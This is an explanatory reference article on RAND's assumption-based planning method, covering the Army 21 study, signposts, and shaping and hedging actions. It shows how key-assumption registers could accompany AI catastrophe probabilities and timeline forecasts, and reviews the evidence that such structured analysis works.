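# Assumption-based planning and key-assumption registers for AI risk estimates

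## What an AI risk estimate assumes and what a register records

Assumption-based planning (ABP) is a method for identifying the assumptions behind a plan, monitoring them and preparing for their failure. RAND, an American research organization, developed it mainly to help the US Army with mid- and long-term planning. A key-assumption register extends the idea to estimates by keeping an up-to-date list of the assumptions an estimate depends on most, with the evidence for each, the signs that it is failing and the planned response. Such a register could accompany published probabilities of AI catastrophe and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Most people see these estimates as a single percentage or year, without the assumptions behind it.

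A forecast of a single year can rest on many assumptions. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The six forecasters work with the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes such forecasts.

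Lifland and colleagues' prediction holds only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development, a condition they state in parentheses. It also relies on an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, of how fast the AI developer Anthropic is now progressing and how much of the recent speed-up comes from AI itself. The forecasters qualify what they infer from that estimate with the words "if they're right". The date also depends on the method: their simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while a fuller model, after they adjusted it to METR's estimate, gave February 2027. They disclose all of this, but a reader who hears only "2027" would not know what the prediction assumes or which news should change the year.

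### Probabilities and dates

Some estimates give the probability of a harmful outcome. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an unusual example, in which the respondents were AI systems. The average answer was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a narrower spread than among human experts.

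Risk scientists often treat a figure like a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century as a subjective probability, since the century happens only once and no frequency can be measured. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a probability expresses an assessor's uncertainty given what the assessor knows, which includes key assumptions. Two people may therefore both answer 10 percent when one expects strong regulation and dangerous technology and the other expects weak regulation and fairly safe technology. The agreement among language models likewise does not show that they share the same reasons, or that their reasons are correct.

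Other estimates give a date, usually as a median with a range. The forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of happening by the median date. An 80 percent range leaves a 10 percent chance that the event comes before the range and the same chance that it comes later or never. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication but that their medians were somewhat later.

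A forecast date also depends on how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor", which requires economic deployment as well as ability. The 69-year gap comes from the wording of the question, so the definition of the event is an early candidate for any register.

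### How assumptions enter the number

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that something else is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of superhuman AI researchers by a certain date if nobody slows development, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. If the forecaster also thinks a slowdown has a 20 percent chance, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 percent. A forecast "assuming no slowdown" reports the 60 percent, which leaves out the chance that the assumption is wrong. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who mistakes the 60 percent for the overall probability will overestimate the chance of superhuman AI researchers by that date.

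Most forecast dates come from a model. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on sound analysis, describes models as tools that often combine quantitative methods and theories with assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates. Some of those assumptions are parameters, which are numbers the modeler enters, and others concern the model's structure, which is the form of the relationships between the numbers.

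A toy timeline model shows the difference between parameters and structure. It uses an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose today's horizon is 10 hours and doubles every 6 months, and the milestone is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it takes four doublings, so the forecast is 24 months. The doubling time and the 160-hour target are parameters, while the assumption that every doubling takes equally long is part of the model's structure.

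Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how far its result moves. The simplest version changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest alone:

| Change to the toy model | Kind of change | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 |
| Doubling time of 4 months instead of 6 | Parameter | 16 |
| Target of 640 hours instead of 160 | Parameter | 36 |
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before | Structure | About 18 |

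The last row alters the model's behavior more fundamentally than the others do, though it looks like the mildest change. If doubling times keep shrinking at that rate, they never add up to more than 30 months. Every target would then arrive within 30 months, however long the task, so raising the target would hardly change the estimated date.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list both problems as weaknesses of their earlier method. It is unclear which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the trend is, which the forecasters note can produce "vastly different predictions". Sarma and colleagues find a similar pair of problems in an older family of models, which estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain.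 Modest changes to one biological parameter can move the forecast by decades. The modelers also make a structural assumption they have not demonstrated, that brain-equivalent computing power would lead to general intelligence.

Forecasters who are unsure about several inputs often use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times on random draws. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Monte Carlo Tool* describes how the user picks the variables to simulate, gives each one a distribution of possible values, and chooses the number of runs. In the toy model, the computer might draw the doubling time 10,000 times from anywhere between 4 and 8 months. The median result would be about 24 months, with 80 percent of results between roughly 18 and 30.

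That range reflects uncertainty about the doubling time but not about the target, which stayed at 160 hours in all 10,000 runs. With a target of 640 hours and the original 6-month doubling time, the answer is 36 months, which is longer than the longest run in the simulation. More runs would not help, because the range covers only the uncertainties the modeler included, and everything else is assumed. *Understanding and measuring uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, cautions that a detailed assessment of data-driven uncertainty may not be worthwhile in a highly uncertain context.

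### A dinner plan in five steps

ABP addresses the same weakness in plans, without arithmetic. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book on the method, explains it through a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The first step is to identify the plan's assumptions, for example that both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening will be warm, and the car works. The second is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan's success rests heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning events could overturn them. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is far more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. The third step defines signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening or failing, such as a forecast of rain that morning. The fourth defines shaping actions, which help an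 assumption hold, such as reserving the table and having the unreliable car repaired. The fifth defines hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail anyway, such as asking a neighbor today about borrowing a car on Friday. Dewar's most useful detail is that the planner may have assumed, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood. An implicit assumption like this, which a plan depends on without stating it, can ruin the evening even though one question would have settled it.

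### Assumption registers and risk registers

Many organizations already keep a risk register, which is easy to confuse with a key-assumption register. *Risk Register*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines one as a central record of current risks for a given scope or organization. Its entries are things that could go wrong, which for the dinner would include food poisoning and a car accident. An AI developer's register might contain "a user obtains help with a biological weapon".

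An assumption register lists statements that must be true for an estimate to hold. The matching entry for the developer might read "our tests would reveal this ability if the model had it". A risk register could easily omit that statement because it describes no harm, but if it is false, the developer's estimate of the weapons risk is worth little. Good news can also make an assumption fail. If governments agreed to slow AI development, the assumption behind the 2027 forecast would fail and the forecast would need revising, even though many people who worry about AI would be relieved.

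Something close to an assumption register already exists in government work. Government Analysis Function guidance asks analysts to keep an assumptions log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. A template that accompanies the *Assumptions and decision log guide* adds the next review date, a red, amber or green quality rating, and a score for how sensitive the result is to the assumption. These fields would also work well for an AI forecast. ABP adds two more, one for the event that would show the assumption failing (a signpost) and one for the planned response. A signpost can prompt an analyst to revisit an assumption as soon as that event occurs, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

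### Why an estimate needs its own test

ABP was designed for plans, which makes it harder to apply to forecasts. In the original RAND report, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. They call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those operations or plans. Dewar later replaced "important" with "load-bearing". A forecast doesn't commit anyone to act, so when one of its assumptions fails, the forecast is wrong but there may be no operation to change.

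Dewar intended assumption-based planning (ABP) to confront uncertainty openly, not to improve such numbers, and writes that how likely a plan is to succeed "does not drive ABP". The ninth chapter, *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes the method's niche as relatively narrow, limited to testing and improving existing plans. A *Book Review* of Dewar's work observes that risk is usually the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness, but that Dewar sets the mathematics aside and asks only which assumptions matter and which could plausibly fail.

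"Load-bearing" therefore needs a second definition. For a plan, the original definition still applies, so an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes. For an estimate, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would move the number past a stated amount or change a decision based on the estimate. This second definition is this reference's own adaptation, not RAND's. The part about decisions resembles a method in the engineering course text *Open Educational Resources*, which measures the sensitivity of a decision by how far a parameter must move before the decision changes.

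The toy model shows that the two halves of the definition can identify different assumptions. If the stated amount is 10 months, only the 160-hour target qualifies, because raising it to 640 hours moves the forecast by 12 months, while the other two changes in the table move it by 8 and about 6. But suppose a government agency needs 20 months to prepare and has decided, based on the 24-month forecast, that it can start today without rushing. A higher target doesn't affect that decision, because it only gives the agency more time. The doubling time does, because any value below 5 months would bring the milestone forward to before the agency is ready. The assumption that doublings take equally long also matters to the decision. Readers can tell which of the three assumptions to watch only if the register names a threshold or a decision.

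This dependence on decisions is the main reason to expect ABP to be useful for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can learn little from a bare probability about what their own actions would change. They recommend conditional forecasts, which show how a timeline shifts under different policies or levels of investment, and concrete triggers for reassessment. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, at which point the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision. ABP calls such a trigger a signpost. Shaping and hedging actions are harder to assign, because a forecaster who sees the signpost can revise a date but usually doesn't run an agency or control a budget. The entries for those actions therefore have to name whoever is relying on the estimate.

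## Army 21: the five steps of assumption-based planning

RAND developed ABP while helping the US Army with Army 21, a planning exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran the exercise to find out how the Army's operational concept, its general account of how it intends to fight, might need to change. Dewar dates the method to 1987, when he and his RAND colleague Morlie Levin devised it. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) describes the study. In a 1993 report, Dewar, Levin and two others turned the approach into a general five-step method.

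### Why RAND gave up planning from trends

The Army had been using trend-based planning. Planners gathered data on trends, extrapolated them, selected the ones that seemed to matter, built a "most likely" future world from them and planned for it. Dewar considers this a good foundation when that world has about a 50 percent chance or more of occurring. Over 30 years the chance is usually much smaller. If a projected world depends on five independent trends, each with an 80 percent chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is only 33 percent. Ben-Horin and Schwarz likewise called projections 30 to 40 years ahead highly speculative in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, and favored comparing a range of visions.

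A planner looking one month ahead knows the organization's goals and only has to choose the means, but one looking several decades ahead may not know what the goals will be. During the Cold War, the Army could count on the Soviet Union being its main opponent for another 10 to 20 years, so its goals became unclear only about 25 years out. After the Soviet collapse, its goals were unclear even in the short term, so a method designed for planning the distant future became useful for the next few years.

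Planners often tried to repair trend-based planning by preparing for a worst case, a single world that contained every known threat. If one of those threats disappears, nobody can tell which preparations it had justified. ABP ties each action to a particular assumption, so planners know which actions to reconsider when they learn something new about that assumption. A register for an AI forecast would need to tie assumptions to parts of the estimate in the same way, so that the forecaster knows which part to change when there is news about an assumption.

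### Step 1: Identify the important assumptions

An assertion can be an assumption whether or not it is true. Dewar treats "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, even though it looks like a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement. Planners are ordered to make some explicit assumptions, such as that NATO will still exist in 20 years, and choose others themselves. Implicit assumptions include those that nobody has noticed and those that an organization would rather not discuss. The Army's planning documents, for example, did not mention the assumption that the country would still have a separate Army in 15 years.

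The Army's doctrine manual was due for revision, so the RAND team chose to examine AirLand Battle-Future, the draft concept expected to shape the new version. The concept looked about 15 years ahead. The team collected the documents available by September 1990, drew out about two dozen assumptions and discussed them with the concept's developers. The two groups agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit.

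Statements that reflect a choice were the most useful clues to a plan's assumptions. An army that plans to "stress offensive operations" could have stressed defense, so it must believe something about the world that favors attack. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals little, since any army would want them. Implicit assumptions take more work to establish because the plan's developers may dispute them. To show that AirLand Battle-Future assumed its long-range weapons would be effective, an analyst had to point to where the concept relied on them, explain how it would be weaker without them, and note that the documents contained no alternative.

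The team then asked which assumptions were important, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" failed this test. The Army had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption about long-range weapons passed, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they didn't work. Of the nine assumptions Dewar prints as a sample, he considers only the implicit ones, which the concept's developers had not written down, arguably important.

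In his 2002 book, Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" and credits this work with changing Army doctrine. The team had identified the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the revised doctrine explicitly addressed the importance of that lead. Dewar dates this episode to 1987, but the draft concept in the 1993 report dates from 1990.

### Step 2: Identify the vulnerable assumptions

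Almost any assumption could fail given enough time, so planners set a planning time horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. They call an assumption vulnerable only if a plausible event could make it fail before then. Dewar calls such events "elements of change". Each must differ from the present, be plausible within the horizon and have some relation to the organization. The last condition is easy to misjudge. By Dewar's account, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity unrelated to their profession, and Japanese firms came to dominate the market.

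The aim is to collect possible events without predicting which will happen. For example, the Army's older operational concept assumed that large American forces would be stationed in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, because the host countries asked the Army to leave, because American voters demanded a withdrawal, or because the threat disappeared. The last of these happened, although planners would not have picked it as the most plausible.

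The team collected elements of change by adapting the Delphi method, which RAND had invented to gather expert opinion without letting one dominant person steer the group. Participants imagined waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that no major nuclear war had occurred. They had to guess the Army's roles, missions and operational concept in the new world. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about that world, and no question could depend on the answer to another.

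The exercise had three rounds. In the first, participants wrote their questions alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and wrote a new set of ten. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each was connected to changes in the Army's concept. The team was interested in the questions themselves, because people ask only about things they think may have changed. The imaginary sleep also kept participants from extrapolating from current events, as they normally would have.

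Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished it. All worked at RAND, though almost half were current Army officers on a fellowship there. They had wide experience of defense, but people from one institution may share blind spots, and no later step would add a change that none of them had imagined.

The team matched the questions to the assumptions in discussion sessions. Dewar admits that they had no systematic procedure for this and calls it a creative process. They took four pairs forward:

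| Assumption | Question that suggested how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? |
| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most of the Army's operations | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? |
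| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? |

When a list of such pairs is too long, Dewar's rule is to drop those with the least risk, which he roughly defines as importance multiplied by the probability that the assumption fails within the horizon. Suppose planners score importance from 1 to 10. An assumption with an importance of 9 and a 5 percent chance of failing has a risk of 0.45, while another with an importance of 3 and a 40 percent chance has a risk of 1.2. The planners would drop the first, even though its failure would do three times as much damage.

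The rule is only as reliable as the probability estimates it uses, and these are hardest to make for changes without precedent. The disappearance of the threat in Europe once seemed so unlikely that planners could easily have dropped it from the list. Dewar therefore advises planners to shorten lists reluctantly and to involve the organization's leaders when they do. The same caution applies to a register for AI risk, where some of the most consequential assumptions concern events that have never happened.

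### Step 3: Define signposts

Dewar requires a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine. The Army 21 team learned how difficult that is at a three-day workshop, where participants worked through four imagined worlds. In each world, one of the four assumptions had failed. Two concerned technology and two concerned politics.

Participants easily found signposts for the world in which American long-range weapons no longer worked well. They could watch for demonstrations of technology that defeats precision guidance or stealth, for the first military systems to use it, and for its spread to other countries. Planners also know roughly how long a military system takes to get from demonstration to deployment, so after a demonstration they can estimate when the assumption would fail.

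The political signs were less clear. In one world, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main global peacekeeper. A single UN intervention would be weak evidence of this shift, and Dewar doubts that even UN interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would be conclusive. Someone would still have to weigh them against American-led interventions and judge when the shift had happened. Participants also considered signs that the Army was turning toward domestic work, including a worsening economy and violent unrest. Despite a concerted effort, they found no single incident that would clearly signal that turn.

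Deception is more of a problem for the technological signposts. Few people would have a reason to fake a UN peacekeeping mission, but an opponent can send false messages, as a bank robber can by brandishing an unloaded gun. An opponent can also keep a weapon secret until it appears in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Dewar concludes that where such a surprise is possible, planners should start some hedging actions immediately.

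In *Tomorrow's Army*, Echevarria (1998) argues that rapid technological change can make signposts conflicting or almost invisible. His main example is Europe's armies before 1914. Their theorists knew that modern weapons had created a deadly zone 1,000 meters deep or more, and they assumed that superior firepower would let attackers cross it. Three wars between 1877 and 1905 provided evidence, but observers could blame terrain, training, leadership or morale for any result that didn't fit. Japanese attacks on Russian positions often succeeded when heavy artillery and machine guns supported them, which seemed to confirm the assumption. The assumption still looked sound for most of the first eight weeks of fighting on the Western Front.

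Echevarria's example shows that people can watch the right events closely and still draw the wrong lesson. It doesn't show how often signposts mislead, because he chose a famous failure. One partial remedy for a register is to write down beforehand which results would count against the assumption and how many it would take. Anyone who wanted to explain away an unwelcome result would then have to change the rule openly.

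### Steps 4 and 5: Define shaping and hedging actions

A shaping action can also help an assumption to fail, so workshop participants first had to decide whether they would welcome each imagined world, and they did not always agree easily. Nobody wanted a world in which American long-range weapons were ineffective, and the fairly obvious shaping action was to spend enough on research to overcome whatever countermeasures a rival might develop. Participants had much more trouble with the world in which the Army lost its global role, because the Army controlled little of what would bring that world about.

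To define hedging actions, planners must treat a plausible failure of an assumption as though it had already happened. Dewar strongly recommends imagining a world in which the assumption has failed, in just enough detail to make the failure vivid. Planners then work out how the organization would respond. The hedging actions are the parts of that response that must begin today to keep it possible. This makes the fifth step the most laborious, and an organization short of time can skip it but takes on more risk by doing so.

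In the world without a global role for the Army, the United Nations called on the American navy and air force but relied on regional armies for land operations. Participants redesigned the Army in three parts: a combat force of three to five divisions that could still fight abroad, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and a part of the active force that would maintain the reserves. Although the exercise was designed to protect a plan, participants came, at least for the moment, to prefer this world, where one of the plan's assumptions had failed, to the existing one. They listed shaping actions to bring it about.

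Dewar also illustrates the steps with a Royal Dutch/Shell example from Peter Schwartz's 1991 book on strategic planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of the region's gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a "Greening of Russia", in which Soviet reform improved relations with the West, the limit disappeared and cheap Soviet gas pushed prices down.

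As signposts, they identified people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell had meanwhile hedged by working harder to cut the cost of the platform. It also avoided overinvesting in new oil fields and, unlike its competitors, declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. A separate project to develop a cleaner, high-performance gasoline was a shaping action, because Shell hoped to sell the fuel at a higher price even if oil became cheap.

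The story shows how the steps fit together, but it is weak evidence for ABP. Shell used its own scenario method. Its preparations also paid off, and companies that prepared just as carefully for a reform that never came are less likely to be written about.

Shaping and hedging can also interfere with each other. Dewar compares the problem to meeting a wild animal. Standing still and looking fierce may prevent an attack, while backing away to gain a head start may provoke one. A more ordinary conflict is over money. Echevarria describes how late nineteenth-century armies put their resources into better guns to help infantry cross the deadly zone, which was a shaping action. That left little for the hedge, which would have been new ways of moving troops.

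### Deciding when to act

Few organizations can take every action at once. Dewar has planners decide which ones to consider now by estimating how soon the assumption may fail, how well they can foresee the failure, and how long the action takes to work.

For the assumption about long-range weapons, suppose (with invented numbers) that a rival could make the weapons ineffective in 12 years at the earliest and that the Army would need 8 years to develop a response. The signpost is a public demonstration of the rival's technology, which would come 5 years before deployment, in year 7 at the earliest. If the Army waited until year 7, its response would be ready in year 15, three years too late. It would therefore have to start by year 4 (12 minus 8), without waiting for the demonstration.

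If demonstrations came 9 years before deployment, the Army could wait for one before starting its 8-year research program. The earliest demonstration would come in year 3, and the Army would finish in year 11, a year before deployment. If there were no warning, the Army would have to ask whether it could act quickly enough after the weapons had failed. It might be able to revise a training manual in time, but it could not complete an 8-year research program.

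Dewar's flowchart for this decision covers only whether a warning will come and whether there will be time to act. It would put the research program on the list to consider now. An appendix to the same report adds the date of failure, which gives the Army up to four years before it must begin, provided it reserves the money in its budget. In the appendix's example, an assumption that is safe for 25 years needs no action for 17 years if the response takes 8. Another assumption is safe for 20 years, but its hedge takes 20 years to complete, so work must begin today.

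The earliest date of failure is usually the least certain of the three estimates. If the rival could succeed in 9 years instead of 12, the Army's four years of slack would shrink to one. The government agency in the toy timeline model likewise had only four months of slack, because it needed 20 months to prepare for an event forecast to be 24 months away. A planner who needs a safe starting date should subtract the preparation time from an early date in the forecast's range. A starting date based on the median would leave even odds that the event comes before the preparations are complete.

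### Why planners treat failures one at a time

An assumption may be vulnerable in several ways, so planners work with pairs of an assumption and one way it could fail. With M pairs, each failure either occurs or does not, which gives 2^M possible combinations. In one of these nothing fails, leaving 2^M − 1 that might need a response. Four pairs give 15 such combinations and ten give 1,023. If each of the 23 Army assumptions had only one way to fail, there would be 8,388,607.

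Dewar avoids the problem by having planners consider each pair on its own, which reduces the number of imagined worlds to M. He allows exceptions when someone can clearly show that a combination needs special attention. If M worlds are still too many, he suggests estimating the cost of working out a response to each pair, dividing it by the pair's risk, and starting with the lowest ratios. Business experience suggests using three to six worlds, because more become unwieldy and fewer show a lack of imagination.

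This simplification can hide conflicts between responses. The redesigned Army, with its three to five combat divisions, might suit a world in which the United Nations keeps the peace, but it would be dangerous if a rival superpower also emerged and broke the assumption of rough parity. A planner who examined the two worlds separately could approve a sensible response to each without noticing that the first response makes the loss of parity worse.

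Treating assumptions separately also obscures common causes. Dewar notes that signs of a Soviet breakup in 1985 would have cast doubt on assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and NATO. If two assumptions each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if they are independent, but 10 percent if the same event would break both. A planner might reasonably ignore a 1 percent chance but not a 10 percent one. In a probability estimate, wrongly treating assumptions as independent directly distorts the result, so the estimate's register should record which assumptions are likely to fail together.

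### A plan without a budget

ABP failed when RAND applied it to an early version of the Army Modernization Memorandum, the Army's strategy for modernizing its equipment. The document ranked everything the Army might want, with no limit on cost. Dewar and his colleagues found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. They could not infer assumptions from the ranking either, since an army with unlimited money could buy every item. The plan became suitable for ABP only after the Army had imposed a budget and the responsible agencies had adjusted the list. It then reflected a much narrower view of what would matter in the future, because planners who give up one capability to pay for another must assume something about which they will need.

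*Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, illustrates how decisions reveal assumptions. Suppose a plan describes Russia as a possible future superpower. Given the same wording, an Army that does nothing about the prospect evidently considers it remote, while one that pays for heavy forces, nuclear weapons and a presence in Europe takes it seriously.

The Army had yet to make many decisions about Force XXI, a later concept, so Dewar and colleagues added a preliminary "Step 0". They separated the documents into statements about the world and actions the Army would take, then tried to join them with the word "therefore". An assumption that led to no action usually meant that the Army still had something to decide. An action that followed from no stated assumption pointed to an implicit one. For instance, the documents called for better ways to prevent soldiers from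 firing on their own side but didn't explain why the need would grow, so the team inferred an assumption that the public would become less tolerant of friendly-fire casualties. They listed 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones.

Building a model forces a forecaster to make choices comparable to budget decisions. In the toy timeline model, the forecaster had to enter 160 hours or some other target, and that choice reveals an assumption about how capable an AI system must be. Readers can't infer such an assumption from a bare probability of catastrophe. Where a model exists, the "therefore" test works in both directions: every input should follow from a stated assumption, and every stated assumption should affect an input. A warning that regulation might slow AI development fails this test if no number in the model depends on regulation.

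## RAND's counterterrorism trial and other tests of the method

The Army 21 study showed that a team can work through the five steps of ABP and produce usable lists, but not that the Army planned any better as a result. ABP's value depends on whether its users find assumptions they would otherwise have missed, whether they act when an assumption fails, and whether their plans or judgments then turn out better. Each of these needs separate evidence, since a planner can write an excellent list of assumptions and never check it again.

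In 1993, Dewar and three colleagues at RAND wrote that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. Even following a plan for many years would not prove it unless someone also followed a competing plan for the same problem, and an army can't fight under two doctrines at once.

They proposed the easier test of whether planners find the method useful. In their view, ABP passed because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had adopted it. By 2002 Dewar could also list the other US services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company as users. Adoption is weak evidence that the method works, because planners may like it for making their work look thorough, and a list of users leaves out anyone who tried the method and dropped it.

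### The counterterrorism workshops

RAND later tried ABP on a public controversy, U.S. counterterrorism strategy. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) reported on two sets of workshops held to see whether ABP could help groups that disagree sharply debate the strategies more systematically. They argue that both experts and ordinary citizens have trouble comparing such strategies because terrorism arouses strong emotions and involves deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, how events are connected or how likely they are.

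Suppose one group wants to concentrate on capturing terrorist leaders, and another on winning over the communities where terrorists recruit. If a moderator asks which strategy is better, each group will repeat its case. ABP might help by having the moderator ask instead what must be true for each strategy to work. The first group might answer that the terrorist organization can't quickly replace its leaders, and both groups can then look at what happened after earlier captures. A register could similarly help two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and 50 percent find the assumption on which they disagree.

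The abstract of the RAND briefing raises the question of whether ABP can help but doesn't answer it, so it shows only that RAND attempted this use. Even a clear success would be evidence only about the quality of the debate, since participants could understand each other's strategies much better and still choose one that fails. A convincing trial would also need comparison groups that debated the same strategies for the same length of time without ABP, because any well-run workshop may calm an argument. Ideally, someone other than the method's developers would run the trial. Dewar, one of those developers, co-wrote the briefing.

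Aaron and colleagues also describe ABP as the foundation for a family of quantitative methods for decisions under deep uncertainty. ABP itself is qualitative, so this link is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach a register of assumptions to a numerical estimate.

### Dewar's two anecdotes

Dewar accepts that the surprises ABP has prevented are hard to count, and offers two cases as indirect evidence. One is the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, which led to changes in Army doctrine. By 2002, Dewar writes, the assumption had become more secure, "if somewhat less relevant". Because the lead lasted, events never tested whether the changes would have helped.

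In the other case, a manufacturing company's plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the long economic boom would continue for the foreseeable future. When Dewar's team pointed this out, the head of planning seemed taken aback, then agreed that it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar concludes that the company was not entirely prepared but "not entirely surprised" either. The team had found an important assumption, but Dewar does not describe any decision that the company made differently as a result.

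Stories like these show that experienced planners can overlook a major assumption and that outsiders using ABP can notice it. The stories don't show how often this happens, because the method's developer chose them from a much larger number of applications, many of them confidential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consultants flag five assumptions in each of 40 plans and that each assumption has a 10 percent chance of failing within two years. About 20 of the 200 assumptions will fail, which gives the consultants 20 impressive stories even if they picked the assumptions at random. The stories also don't show that ABP was necessary, since an outsider with no method might have asked the manufacturer about a recession.

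Dewar's one claim about frequency is that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This is more informative than either story, although the people who applied the method also judged which assumptions counted. Dewar also acknowledges the method's limits and expects it to reveal little in a fairly stable world. At a 1995 Air Force symposium on planning methods, Dewar was the only presenter to discuss the weaknesses of their own method.

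Dewar suggests that planners show their list to someone new and explain that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. The newcomer often adds one that seems obvious, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions come to light this way. This would suit a published forecast particularly well, because the forecaster can ask every reader for missing assumptions.

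### The key assumptions check and related experiments

Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. The analyst writes down the current judgment, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, stated or not, and asks why each item should be true and what could make it false. The CIA's Sherman Kent Center describes traditional intelligence analysis as logically processing the available evidence to produce forecasts or explanations, and the check covers what the analyst has added to that evidence.

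Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, give an example that suits the check. An officer predicts that the enemy will attack in the south because it has had the most success there and because its likely target, best supplies and best roads are there. Even if all four facts are correct, the officer is assuming that the enemy will take the easiest route, and an enemy who hopes to surprise the defenders may not.

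Cohen and colleagues tested whether training helps officers notice such assumptions. Forty-three US Army officers took part, of whom 29 received the training and 8 served as a control group. The training lasted 90 minutes. Officers first recalled a time when they had been completely confident of an assessment, then had to come up with alternatives, which exposed assumptions hidden in the original. They also recalled times when events had surprised them, and practiced reinterpreting conflicting information or building a new account that explained all of it.

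The test used a fictional invasion of an island nation. Officers read an assessment of the situation, rated how much they agreed with it, and explained why in writing. They then read new information and repeated the exercise. The researchers counted the officers' reasons, judged their quality and relevance, and compared the officers' ratings with those of experts.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the training helped officers produce more accurate arguments, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of arguments or in their overall quality. The gain was mainly in relevance, since trained officers wrote significantly fewer neutral statements that neither supported nor opposed the assessment. The training also moderated a tendency to abandon an assessment too readily on some problems and to cling to it too long on others, without making officers less confident overall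 or oversensitive to new information. That is reassuring for registers, because forecasters who have just listed many ways they could be wrong might otherwise overreact to news.

The experiment is closer to a fair test than Dewar's anecdotes, because it had a control group and measured both groups before and after the training. But with only eight controls, a single unusual officer makes up an eighth of the group. The researchers also analyzed the problems separately, which makes a false positive more likely. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. The officers were also criticizing an assessment they were given, whereas a forecaster writing a register has to find the gaps in their own reasoning, which may well be harder.

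Other experiments have tested different structured analytic techniques, the family of fixed procedures that includes the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a summary of a RAND review, describes the earlier experimental evidence as limited and lists two studies with mixed results. In 2000, Folker, at the Joint Military Intelligence College, ran two controlled experiments with analysts from the military's regional intelligence centers. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved their accuracy in one experiment but not in the other.

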